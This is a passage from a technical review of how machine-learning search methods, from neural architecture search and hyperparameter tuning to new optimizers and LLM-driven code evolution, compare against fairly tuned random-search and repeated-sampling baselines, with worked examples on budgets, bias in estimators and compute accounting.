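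The image experiments used NAS-Bench-101, a public table of the accuracies of 423,624 small networks that other researchers had trained. Agreement was somewhat better here but declined as the search space grew, from a tau of 0.441 among 91 architectures to 0.195 in the full table. In larger spaces, more architectures share the same weights, and weights that suit one may not suit another.

The most informative experiment replaced the shared-weight scores with true accuracies from the table and left the search methods otherwise unchanged. The average accuracy of the architectures found by ENAS rose from 91.83% to 93.54%, and that of NAO from 92.59% to 93.08%. The change in rank was larger. With shared weights, the best architecture ENAS found in ten runs ranked 96,939th, just inside the top 23%. Ten random draws would all miss the top 23% with probability 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, so they would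 have about a 93% chance of finding a better architecture. With true accuracies, ENAS's best architecture ranked 4,610th, and ten random draws would have about a 10% chance of beating it.

Reinforcement learning could therefore find good architectures once its feedback was accurate. The 90% figure exaggerates its advantage, however, because random search got only ten draws, while reinforcement learning could look up the true accuracy of many architectures in each run. Random search should have been allowed as many lookups. With about 275, it would have a 95% chance of finding an architecture at least as good as the best one from ENAS.

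Other evidence on weight sharing is mixed. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found some correlation between shared-weight and true rankings, but not enough to choose an architecture by. The architecture that the shared weights ranked first was actually between 15th and 19th. Bender and colleagues had earlier found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, but Yu and colleagues point out that Bender's group trained the shared weights differently and estimated the correlation from a small subset of architectures. How well weight sharing works seems to depend on such details, so anyone relying on it needs to check the ranking in their own setup.

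### Where search methods beat random search

*Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, describes random search as less efficient than either evolutionary or weight-sharing methods. There is good evidence for the claim about evolution. Real and colleagues compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search using the same code to build, train and test networks. They ran each method five times, evaluating 20,000 models per run. They had tuned the two adaptive methods beforehand in separate runs, trying five configurations for evolution and eight for reinforcement learning, and left those runs out of the results.

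Both adaptive methods found more accurate architectures than random search. Evolution improved fastest at the start, and reinforcement learning had caught up by the end. The advantage over random search remained when Real and colleagues enlarged the best architectures and trained them fully. Random search is hard to beat here because 20,000 random draws have a 95% chance of including an architecture from the top 0.015% of the space. To do better, a method must either find even rarer architectures or spend more trials near the top, which gives it more chances of producing a winner in the evaluation.

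The budgets matched in number of models but not exactly in compute, because reinforcement learning produced networks that took more compute to run. Li and Talwalkar also object that random search with early stopping would have been a stronger baseline, since it can try many more architectures with the same compute. The experiment shows that evolution chooses candidates better than chance does, but not that it needs the least compute to reach a given accuracy.

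*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports a smaller success, on the task of labeling every pixel in an image. Twenty architectures from a trained controller scored reliably higher than 20 random ones, after both short and longer training. Rankings after short training also predicted rankings after longer training fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73 for the controller's architectures and 0.90 for the random ones, where 1 means identical rankings.

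The strongest evidence against random search comes from hyperparameter tuning. In *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) report on a competition they ran in 2020. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to predict the scores of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks the next settings by balancing high predicted scores against high uncertainty, because testing uncertain settings can improve the model.

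Sixty-five teams submitted optimizers. For each problem, an optimizer received the allowed range of each setting and made 16 rounds of eight guesses, with only the resulting scores as feedback. Teams could practice on public problems, and a second, hidden set determined the leaderboard during the contest. The final ranking used 60 further hidden problems, on which each entry counted only once. Turner and colleagues repeated every run 30 times, and 100 times for the top 20 teams, so that the prizes would not depend on lucky random seeds.

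On the final problems, 61 of the 65 teams beat random search, and 23 beat TuRBO, the strongest optimizer the organizers supplied. TuRBO scored 88.9 on a scale where 0 is the average result of a single random guess and 100 means finding the best known solution every time. Bayesian methods were consistently effective. The supplied evolutionary optimizers did clearly worse, probably because they usually need thousands of evaluations and had only 128. A 2025 review, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers*, notes that entries combining several optimizers, or using experience from earlier problems, tended to beat individual optimizers.

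The organizers were not neutral, since they set up the contest with the stated aim of showing that Bayesian optimization is superior, and one of them worked for a company that sells tuning as a service. But hidden test problems and a single final evaluation left little room for that preference to affect the result. A more important limitation is that the contest scored optimizers on validation performance, so their gains over random search may not be equally large on new data.

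These successes do not contradict the disappointing results for NAS. In the competition and in the experiments of Real and colleagues, each score came from a model trained for that trial, so the search had reasonable information to learn from. ENAS and DARTS had to learn from shared weights, in search spaces where most architectures were about equally good. Bergstra and Bengio's results show the effect of the search space alone. Random search did best where a large share of settings worked well and struggled where the good regions were small.

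### When a search method earns its complexity

Running both random baselines alongside a new method makes it possible to tell where a gain came from.

| Result | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| One random candidate scores about as well as the searched one | The search space and training recipe |
| Random search beats a single random candidate and equals the new method | Choosing among many candidates, by any method |
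| The new method beats random search at a matched budget, over repeated runs | The search method |
| The new method beats random search only on the dataset used to tune it | Tuning to that dataset |

Only the third result justifies a more complicated method, and even then the size of the gain matters. Li and Talwalkar suggest expressing the gain as how many times more compute random search would need to do equally well. Most users would be better off with the simpler program if the multiple is 1.2, but the extra code is clearly worthwhile if it is ten and each trial takes hours on a GPU. The multiple also depends on the target performance, since random search finds good candidates quickly and exceptional ones very slowly. Lindauer and Hutter therefore recommend plotting performance against compute instead of reporting only the final score.

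This recommendation is one of 14 in their checklist. Three concern releasing code, including advice not to wait until it is tidy, because that may never happen. Eight concern fair comparison, such as running both random baselines, repeating runs and doing ablations. Three concern reporting, including how the researchers tuned the search method itself and what resources the whole process required.

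Lindauer and Hutter also object to the usual table in which a new method's accuracy appears beside figures copied from older papers. Such figures are not comparable if the papers used different search spaces or training recipes, even when the dataset is the same. Lindauer and Hutter propose comparing methods on a shared benchmark that fixes the dataset, the search space and the training code. With a table such as NAS-Bench-101, researchers can look up a network's accuracy instead of training it, so anyone can repeat a random search hundreds of times. The DARTS space contains more than 10¹⁸ architectures, too many to list in full, so NAS-Bench-301 predicts their accuracy using data from about 60,000 trained architectures.

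Shared benchmarks do not help if they are too easy or too few. Lindauer and Hutter found that random search often came within 0.5% of the best possible result on the benchmarks of the time, leaving little room for a better method to improve on it. Even after more than 300 NAS papers had followed Zoph and Le's, most evaluations still used the same two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, so a method that works on both may suit only those two.

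More recent work suggests that the concern was justified. *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (2024) tested search methods on eight datasets, including new ones that nobody could have used for tuning. In the DARTS space, random search often beat PC-DARTS or DrNAS, two successors of DARTS. DrNAS scored highest on two of the eight datasets but was 10% behind the other methods on another. Precomputed tables could not have shown this because they only include datasets on which someone has already trained the networks.

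Weight sharing is still used, sometimes with an added safeguard. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (November 2026) scores candidates with shared weights and uses predicted gains to propose more of them. It then ranks candidates again in an independent step before training the chosen architecture at full width. This second ranking should catch some of the ranking errors that Yu and colleagues measured. For a fair comparison, random search should get the same second ranking, because a good final check can make up for a poor search.

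## Giving both sides the same tuning and compute

Besides random search, most papers compare a new system with an established one, and that comparison can be unfair even when the test is the same. Developers may tune the new system for months but run the old one at its default settings, in which case some of the gain comes from tuning. They may also leave out some of the resources used to develop the new system, such as those used in the search that produced it, although the old system might have improved just as much with the same resources.

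### Retuning an older network

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. By 2016 it looked outdated because newer designs had better published scores on Penn Treebank. One of the best was a recurrent cell that Zoph and Le had found by neural architecture search (NAS). In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic optimizer to tune the LSTM, the NAS cell and another recent design, the recurrent highway network.

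| Network | Best earlier perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first with 24 million weights, while the published NAS cell had 54 million. Melis and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that a gap of 1.0 is larger than noise, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is probably real, though small. Another group, working at the same time, got an LSTM to 57.3.

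Tuning on this scale takes a lot of compute. The optimizer needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM, although it adjusted only a handful of settings, mainly the learning rate and several rates of dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorization). Training techniques also affected the results. All three networks used the same recent techniques, and removing either of two of them made the best LSTM five to six points worse. Equal tuning therefore has to include giving the old system the same training techniques as the new one.

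Borrowed settings were another source of error. Earlier researchers had often reused settings tuned on Penn Treebank for Wikitext-2, a larger text collection. An LSTM with borrowed settings reached a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, while the same type of network reached 65.9 after being tuned on that dataset. This difference is larger than any gap on Wikitext-2 between the three designs with 24 million weights each.

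Melis and colleagues concede that their setup might favor LSTMs. On the two word-based datasets, they tested the NAS cell only in a single layer, and on a third, character-based dataset, the larger versions of the three networks performed almost equally well. The evidence that the designs are about equally good is stronger than the evidence that the LSTM is best. Either way, the published lead of the newer designs had mostly come from unequal tuning.

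### How the winner depends on the budget

When two methods are compared using the same number of tuning trials, the result may not hold for a different number, because some methods work tolerably with almost any settings while others need many trials but then do better. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends reporting the expected best validation score for every budget from one trial up to the number run. If the trials used random settings, these values can be calculated from the scores of a single search, without extra experiments.

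Suppose a search has produced B scores. Let F(v) be the share of them that are at most v, and F⁻(v) the share that are below v. The estimated best score from n trials is

E[best of n] = Σᵥ v · (F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the distinct scores. All n trials score at most v with probability F(v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all of them score below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v.

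For example, suppose four trials of method A gave accuracies of 70, 72, 74 and 76, and four trials of method B gave 60, 64, 72 and 80. With n = 2, the chance that B's best score is 80 is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The chances for 72, 64 and 60 are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so B's expected best score is 73.25.

| Trials (n) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.00 | 69.00 |
| 2 | 74.25 | 73.25 |
| 3 | 74.88 | 75.56 |
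| 4 | 75.23 | 76.95 |

Method A performs better with one or two trials, and method B performs better with three or more. Someone who reports only the best of four trials would recommend B even to users who can run only one, and most of those users would do better with A.

Dodge, Card and colleagues found the same reversal in real comparisons. On a task that sorts film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, beat a convolutional network when each had fewer than ten trials. With more trials, the network did better. But each trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so ten trials of the network took as long as 250 of logistic regression. Matching budgets by number of trials favors the slower method, so any claim that budgets were matched has to specify the unit.

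Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimates are too low on average for any n above one, because it can count the same trial twice. In the example above, with n = 2, the formula puts method A one point ahead, but averaging the best result over the six possible pairs of different trials gives both methods 74.67. Tang and colleagues proposed this averaging, which removes the bias. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the original formula picked the wrong network on average for budgets of 20 to 25.

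Removing the bias does not necessarily make comparisons more reliable, because an unbiased estimate can vary more from one set of trials to the next. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better than the unbiased one did. In practice, it helps to run many more trials than the budget of interest, because the three estimators then give nearly the same result.

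A comparison with unequal tuning budgets is still informative if the side with less tuning wins, because more tuning for that side would not reverse the result. If the other side wins, readers can't tell whether the method or the extra tuning was responsible. Readers need to know the budgets to apply this rule, but Dodge, Card and colleagues found that few papers reported them. Among 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

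### Choosing the ranges

Even when both sides get the same number of trials, the person who sets the search ranges can decide which side wins. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this with optimizers, the rules that turn error gradients into changes to a network's weights. An influential earlier study had concluded that simple optimizers gave better test accuracy than Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Cooper and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, which trained an image network on CIFAR-10. They first tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam again did worse. When they also tuned ε, a constant that people normally set close to zero, the difference disappeared.

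Adam divides each step by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient for that weight. If ε is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like Heavy Ball, one of the simple optimizers in the comparison. The wider range included such values of ε, so Adam could hardly do worse than Heavy Ball. Cooper and colleagues knew that Adam could behave this way and chose the example partly for that reason. Both results are correct for their ranges, and the mistake was to draw a general conclusion about adaptive optimizers from one of them.

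Their other example has no such explanation. They trained an LSTM on Wikitext-2 with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, a related optimizer, and ran each combination of optimizer and learning-rate grid ten times. Nesterov performed better when the grid was 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball performed better when it was only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Either grid would look reasonable in a paper. Error bars do not protect against this, because they measure only the noise within one grid.

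Cooper and colleagues suggest accepting a conclusion only if it survives many searches. They ran 200 random trials for each optimizer on CIFAR-10, repeatedly drew small samples of the results, and recorded which conclusion each sample supported. About 79% of the samples went against the claim that the simplest optimizer beats Adam, so they would reject the claim at a threshold of 75% and conclude nothing at 80%. The method still depends on the starting ranges, which the researchers had adjusted until Adam stopped improving, so it tests a conclusion's stability more than its truth.

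The same problem arises when an agent rewrites its own harness. The loop may be free to change prompts, tools, memory and the number of attempts, while the researchers tune at most the original agent's sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A fairer comparison would let an ordinary HPO program vary the same settings in the original agent, with as many evaluations as the loop used.

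### Optimizers for language models

Researchers have proposed many optimizers to replace AdamW, the version of Adam usually used to train language models, and have often claimed that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that much of this advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. Several of the earlier papers had used a training recipe from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

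Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. For each one, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it reduced the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of training text. Using the same settings for every optimizer would have been unfair, because the best weight decay (a penalty on large weights) was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

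Speedup was measured as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer had used. No optimizer exceeded 1.4 in the main comparison. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of scaling each weight separately. Their speedup fell to about 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion weights. They also take up to 10% more computation per step, which would cancel most of that saving in text. On ten standard tests, the largest Muon model averaged 66.98 and the AdamW model 67.15.

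Earlier claims held up better when the baseline had been set up carefully. The Soap paper tuned its baseline, AdamW, separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. The paper on another optimizer, Sophia, also tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, so the best learning rate for AdamW in that code was too low for normal training. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models with under half a billion weights.

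Other researchers dispute how far the advantage shrinks. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) cites a study that found a steady twofold speedup for Muon on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion weights, and argues that such gains depend on adjusting the settings correctly as models grow. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon over most training lengths. Wen and colleagues may have put Muon at a disadvantage on their largest models, because they predicted the settings from smaller models and report checking the prediction with a full tuning run only for AdamW. Poor tuning can make a new method look worse as well as better, so the size of Muon's advantage on large models remains uncertain, but this does not justify the original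 claims that relied on an untuned AdamW.

### Understated scores before training

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is now a standard way to train LLMs to reason. In 2025 several widely shared papers reported gains with surprisingly little feedback, such as random rewards, a single training problem, or rewards for the model's own confidence. Gains from confidence rewards would be self-improvement in a strong sense, because the model gets no outside information about which answers are right.

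Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than the models' developers, the Qwen team, had published. In several cases, the model after training scored below the original model when that model was tested correctly. The sampling temperature, the prompt and the program that extracts the final answer can all lower a capable model's score. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model to put its answer where that program can extract it, even if the model learns no mathematics. Better testing of the original model would therefore have produced some of the reported gains without training.

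*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates better formatting from better reasoning in one model. Short training mainly improved formatting, and about 86% of the total strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps. But when training continued for 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient scoring, which makes allowance for formatting, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A gain reported over a weak baseline therefore mixes better reasoning with better formatting, but this does not show that the training method fails.

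Unequal testing budgets can have the same effect as unequal prompts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that some headline gains are measured against a baseline that had a different budget from the trained model. It also warns that a trained model may answer questions it used to decline, which can raise both its accuracy and its number of confident errors. A before-and-after comparison should therefore give both sides the same number of attempts, use the same answer-extraction program, and put equal effort into finding the best prompt and temperature for each.

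### What early searches cost

The first architecture searches used far more computation than the networks they competed with. In a later paper, published in 2017, Zoph and three colleagues reported that the original search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, which is 22,400 GPU-days. The paper gave the total as 22,400 GPU-hours, which is too low by a factor of 24. Even with a correct total, readers still need a comparison with a simpler method.

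In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) tested their method, a form of random search with early stopping, against several Bayesian optimizers and ordinary random search. They ran ordinary random search twice, once with the same budget as the other methods and once with double. The doubled random search was competitive with the Bayesian optimizers. The Bayesian optimizers had half the resources, so they may still have been useful, but their advantage in that experiment was roughly a factor of two or less, which a user could also get by renting a second machine. The equivalent test for a self-improving agent is to give the original agent twice the budget per task and see whether it matches the improved one.

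Accounting errors can also make a search seem to use more resources than it did. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that the search behind the Evolved Transformer, an architecture for language tasks, emitted about 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. That is roughly what five American cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included, and the comparison became famous. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) put the figure at 3.2 tons, about 88 times lower.

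Most of the difference arose because the estimate assumed full-size models, while the search had tested its candidates on a small stand-in task. This inflated the result almost 19-fold. The remaining factor of about five came from assuming less efficient chips and an average data center. Patterson's group included Google researchers who had worked on the search and had access to its records, while Strubell and colleagues had to rely on published details. The lower figure is much better founded, although it comes from the company whose emissions were in question. If the original paper had reported its energy use, nobody would have needed to estimate it. The search also only had to be run once, so comparing its emissions with those from training a single model is misleading whichever estimate is used.

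### A full account of the cost

A useful account separates the costs of finding a system from the costs of using it.

| Cost | What to include | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery run | Every round, with rejected candidates | Once |
| Failed runs | Crashes, restarts and whole searches that found nothing | Once |
| Tuning the method | Pilot runs that chose the search's own settings and prompts | Once, or again for each new kind of task |
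| Evaluation | Training or running each candidate, and any model that grades it | During discovery, and during use if the system tests its own answers |
| Model calls | All calls, including summaries, memory and planning | During discovery and use |
| Final training or run | Whatever produces the result the user receives | At each use |

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* gives a formula for a common case in which researchers run k searches and then test the k resulting architectures to choose one:

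total = k · (T_search + T_valid) + T_final

If each of four searches takes one GPU-day, each test takes half a GPU-day, and training the chosen network takes two, the total is 4 × 1.5 + 2 = 8 GPU-days. A paper that called this a "one-day search" would be reporting an eighth of the compute. Lindauer and Hutter also count the tuning of the search method as part of its running time whenever a new dataset requires it. Otherwise, people have only replaced designing networks by hand with tuning the search method by hand. They also ask researchers to report hardware and software versions, because a newer GPU can account for an entire difference in speed.

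Agents use extra compute that is easy to miss, such as calls to a model that only summarizes earlier attempts. One remedy is to add up the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from every call, as Xu, Han and colleagues do in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026). They also point out that the budget for the agent AIDE² discovered leaves out the run of about eight days that produced it.

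A comparison can leave out the discovery run if it is meant to help someone choose between two finished agents. That person needs to know how the agents perform at the same cost per task, and the money developers have already spent is irrelevant to the choice. But a comparison meant to show that the loop is an efficient way to improve agents has to count everything the loop consumed. The baseline should then get the same total budget, perhaps for HPO on the original agent or for more attempts at each task.

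### When a discovery run pays for itself

Suppose a discovery run costs D and the resulting system saves s each time someone uses it, for results of the same quality. After N uses the net saving is N · s − D, so the run breaks even after

N = D / s

uses. If the run costs $20,000 and the new agent saves $0.50 per task, it breaks even after 40,000 tasks. A company that handles a million similar tasks a year recovers the money in about two weeks, while a research group with 500 tasks never does.

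The break-even point is sensitive to both numbers. If only one discovery run in four produces a useful agent, the expected cost of a success is $80,000, and the break-even point moves to 160,000 tasks. If the measurements are consistent with a saving anywhere between $0.20 and $0.80 per task, a $20,000 run breaks even between 25,000 and 100,000 tasks. The agent also has to stay in use that long, and a harness built around the weaknesses of one model may lose its value when a better model replaces it.

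This calculation should use the tuned version of the old system. Suppose $2,000 of ordinary tuning would have saved $0.40 per task. The discovery run costs $18,000 more than tuning and saves only another $0.10 per task, so it would take 180,000 tasks to recover the extra cost, more than four times as many as in the comparison with the untuned agent.

Retuning is the main one-time use of compute when adopting a new optimizer. A speedup of 1.1 saves about 9% of a training run's compute, since 1 − 1/1.1 is 0.09, and a speedup of 1.4 saves about 29%. If finding good settings takes 30% of a run's compute, the total savings exceed the tuning compute by the fourth run at a speedup of 1.1 and by the second at 1.4. A laboratory planning one very large run would gain from neither optimizer unless it could do the tuning on much smaller models.

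Some discoveries have no break-even point of this kind. If the new system solves problems that the old one cannot solve at any affordable budget, there is no saving per use to divide by, so the relevant figure is the full cost of each solved problem. Claiming that the old system would have failed still requires a serious attempt to solve the problems with it, using the same total budget.

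## Comparing LLM-driven search with simple alternatives

When an LLM proposes the candidates, the equivalent of random search is to ask the model for many independent answers, test them all and keep the best. This takes a few lines of code, yet developers of elaborate LLM search systems have often left it out of their comparisons. In 2026 several groups compared such systems with this method and other simple alternatives, and found that much of the added complexity contributed little. Letting the model revise its programs after seeing test results helped on some tasks.

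### How code evolution works

Code evolution is a search over computer programs that uses an LLM to modify them. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which is not public. OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve are open alternatives. A typical problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each candidate is a program that outputs the circles' positions and sizes, and a short separate program checks that no circles overlap, then adds up the radii.

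Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, describe another open system. One round of its search goes roughly as follows:

1. The system keeps an archive of programs it has already tested. It sorts them by features such as properties of the code or running time, and stores the best program of each type so that the archive stays varied.
2. It picks one stored program, the parent, to modify.
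3. It writes a prompt containing the parent, some of the parent's own ancestors and a few other stored programs as "inspirations".
4. The LLM chooses a passage of the parent and writes a replacement for it.
5. The system runs the new program under time and memory limits. A program that crashes scores zero.
6. A program that runs joins the population, and it enters the archive if it beats the stored program of its type.

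When the system is refining good programs, it chooses each parent with probability proportional to 1/rank. With four stored programs, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the best program becomes the parent 48% of the time and the worst 12%. At other times, the system encourages new approaches by picking parents uniformly, leaving out the ancestors and having a second LLM rewrite the prompt. Several populations also run side by side and occasionally exchange their best programs.

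This is close to the evolutionary search of Real and colleagues, except that an LLM's edits replace random mutations. Neither search is recursive.

### Repeated sampling on nine mathematical problems

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two baselines. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the LLM repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, randomly picks three that ran successfully, regardless of score, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. It starts afresh after ten such generations. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings of its own, sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

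Each method had a $20 budget for model calls on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which left out the expert hints that ShinkaEvolve's developers had written for circle packing.

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
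| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
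| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, but both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied. Without the ties, independent sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. The results support the claim that sequential sampling is about as good as ShinkaEvolve, but independent sampling looks somewhat worse.

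The main weakness is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. In a separate test, they ran it three times on circle packing with a plain prompt, and only one run reached the result that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published. Repeating the single runs could therefore change the count of wins in either direction, by chance alone.

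For the baselines they had more data, because they generated more programs than $20 would buy. If c of n sampled programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a budget of k programs would have included at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If ten of 2,000 programs match and the budget covers 500, the chance is about 94%. This calculation accounts for luck in the baseline but treats ShinkaEvolve's score as fixed, although that score came from one run and could easily have been different.

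There is little sign that the researchers made ShinkaEvolve look worse than it is. It could not compete with the baselines at its default settings, so they changed several of those settings to help it. One of the three researchers works at Sakana AI, and a member of the ShinkaEvolve team helped with the runs.

The comparison is weaker evidence about expensive searches. AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, found an arrangement of 593 spheres for the kissing-number problem, while the baselines reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues expect simple methods to remain competitive at larger budgets. They cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

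They also tested the methods on ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE on six and independent sampling beat it on two. AIDE is an agent designed for such competitions by some of the people who later built AIDE². The LLM's first drafts for these competitions almost never ran without errors, so the researchers had to let both baselines debug their programs. The baselines evidently needed error messages for this task, but not an archive.

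Assumpção and colleagues provide good evidence that some evolution systems are better than others, so the design of the loop can matter. With the same LLM, settings and budget for each system, CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems, ahead of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. After testing CodeEvolve with parts removed, they concluded that its strength came from the parts working together. Judging whether the best system is worth its complexity requires comparing it with repeated sampling from the same model at the same cost.

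### The token price of a tested program

Any search has to divide its budget between writing new programs and improving old ones. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a token ledger, a running total of the tokens used in every model call. If call c reads p_c tokens and writes q_c, the total after n calls is

S_n = Σ (p_c + q_c), summed over calls 1 to n

The ledger also records the total at the moment each program comes back from the model. The average price of a tested program within a budget of b tokens is then

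π_b = b / (number of programs tested within b)

A search that tests 96 programs with 600,000 tokens uses an average of 6,250 tokens per program, while one that tests 27 uses about 22,200. Longer prompts raise this average, as do calls that produce no program, such as requests for advice on what to try next. Because the ledger records the total tokens used by the time each program is tested, a single run also shows how well the search would have done with any smaller token budget.

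The main experiment used the 40 problems of ALE-Bench, which come from programming contests run by the company AtCoder. These problems, such as planning a patrol route for a car with a camera, have no known exact solution. Each search could use 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, which cost about four dollars. The search received its programs' results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score, measured in AtCoder's performance points. Xu and colleagues ran each search three times and recorded their predictions in advance.

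| Search | How it uses the budget | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Independent programs, never revised | 96 | 6,250 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | Changes to archived programs | 27 | 22,200 | 1402 |
| Sequential refinement | One long chain of revisions | 36 | 16,700 | 1458 |
| Independent refinement | Fresh starts, six turns each | 54 | 11,100 | 1560 |
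| FlashEvolve | Fresh starts, returns to the best program, restarts | 41 | 14,600 | 1542 |

Independent refinement beat best-of-N by 133 points although it tested little more than half as many programs. In each attempt, the LLM wrote a program from the problem statement, received its results on the public cases and revised it for a few turns. It then started the next attempt from nothing. The port, an adaptation of ShinkaEvolve that records every call in the ledger, scored 158 points less than independent refinement. OpenEvolve, which also keeps an archive, scored lower too, with 1362 against 1563 for independent refinement in a separate batch with 50 public cases.

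Refining programs using feedback improved results in this experiment, but keeping an archive did not. Inspiration programs took up 46% of each prompt in which the port requested a change, and a fifth of those calls produced no program to test. The port used more tokens per tested program, but this explains only part of its lower score, because it also gained less from each program. With 1.2 million tokens, it tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve tested with half as many tokens, but still scored 108 points lower.

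Xu and colleagues' own method, FlashEvolve, extends refinement by returning to the best program so far, stopping attempts that stall and restarting with a different algorithm. They report that none of this produced a reliable gain over independent refinement. They also tested the effect of the feedback by reducing it to the total score and the number of cases on which the program worked. The share of partly failing programs that the LLM fully repaired in its next turn fell from 52% to 36%. Final scores also dropped, but by no more than chance could explain.

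The advantage of refinement over plain sampling is less certain with other models and problems. With GPT-5.2 on the same 40 problems, independent refinement led best-of-N by 78 points, but with Gemini 3 Flash it led by only 25, which is within the noise. On ten contests held after Claude's knowledge cutoff, best-of-N was slightly ahead, reaching 75.2% of the best result from any of the searches, while independent refinement reached 73.2%. A long chain of revisions without fresh starts reached only 65.2%, so refinement can also waste a budget on an unpromising first idea.

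The result for archives depends partly on how the port works. In its published ALE-Bench runs, ShinkaEvolve started from programs that another agent had written, whereas the port had to write its own starting program within the budget, which took 279,000 tokens on one problem. An archive might also help more in a longer search, since the port was still improving at 1.2 million tokens. But with budgets of a few dollars per problem, neither Xu and colleagues nor Gideoni and colleagues found a benefit from ShinkaEvolve's archive that justified its cost.

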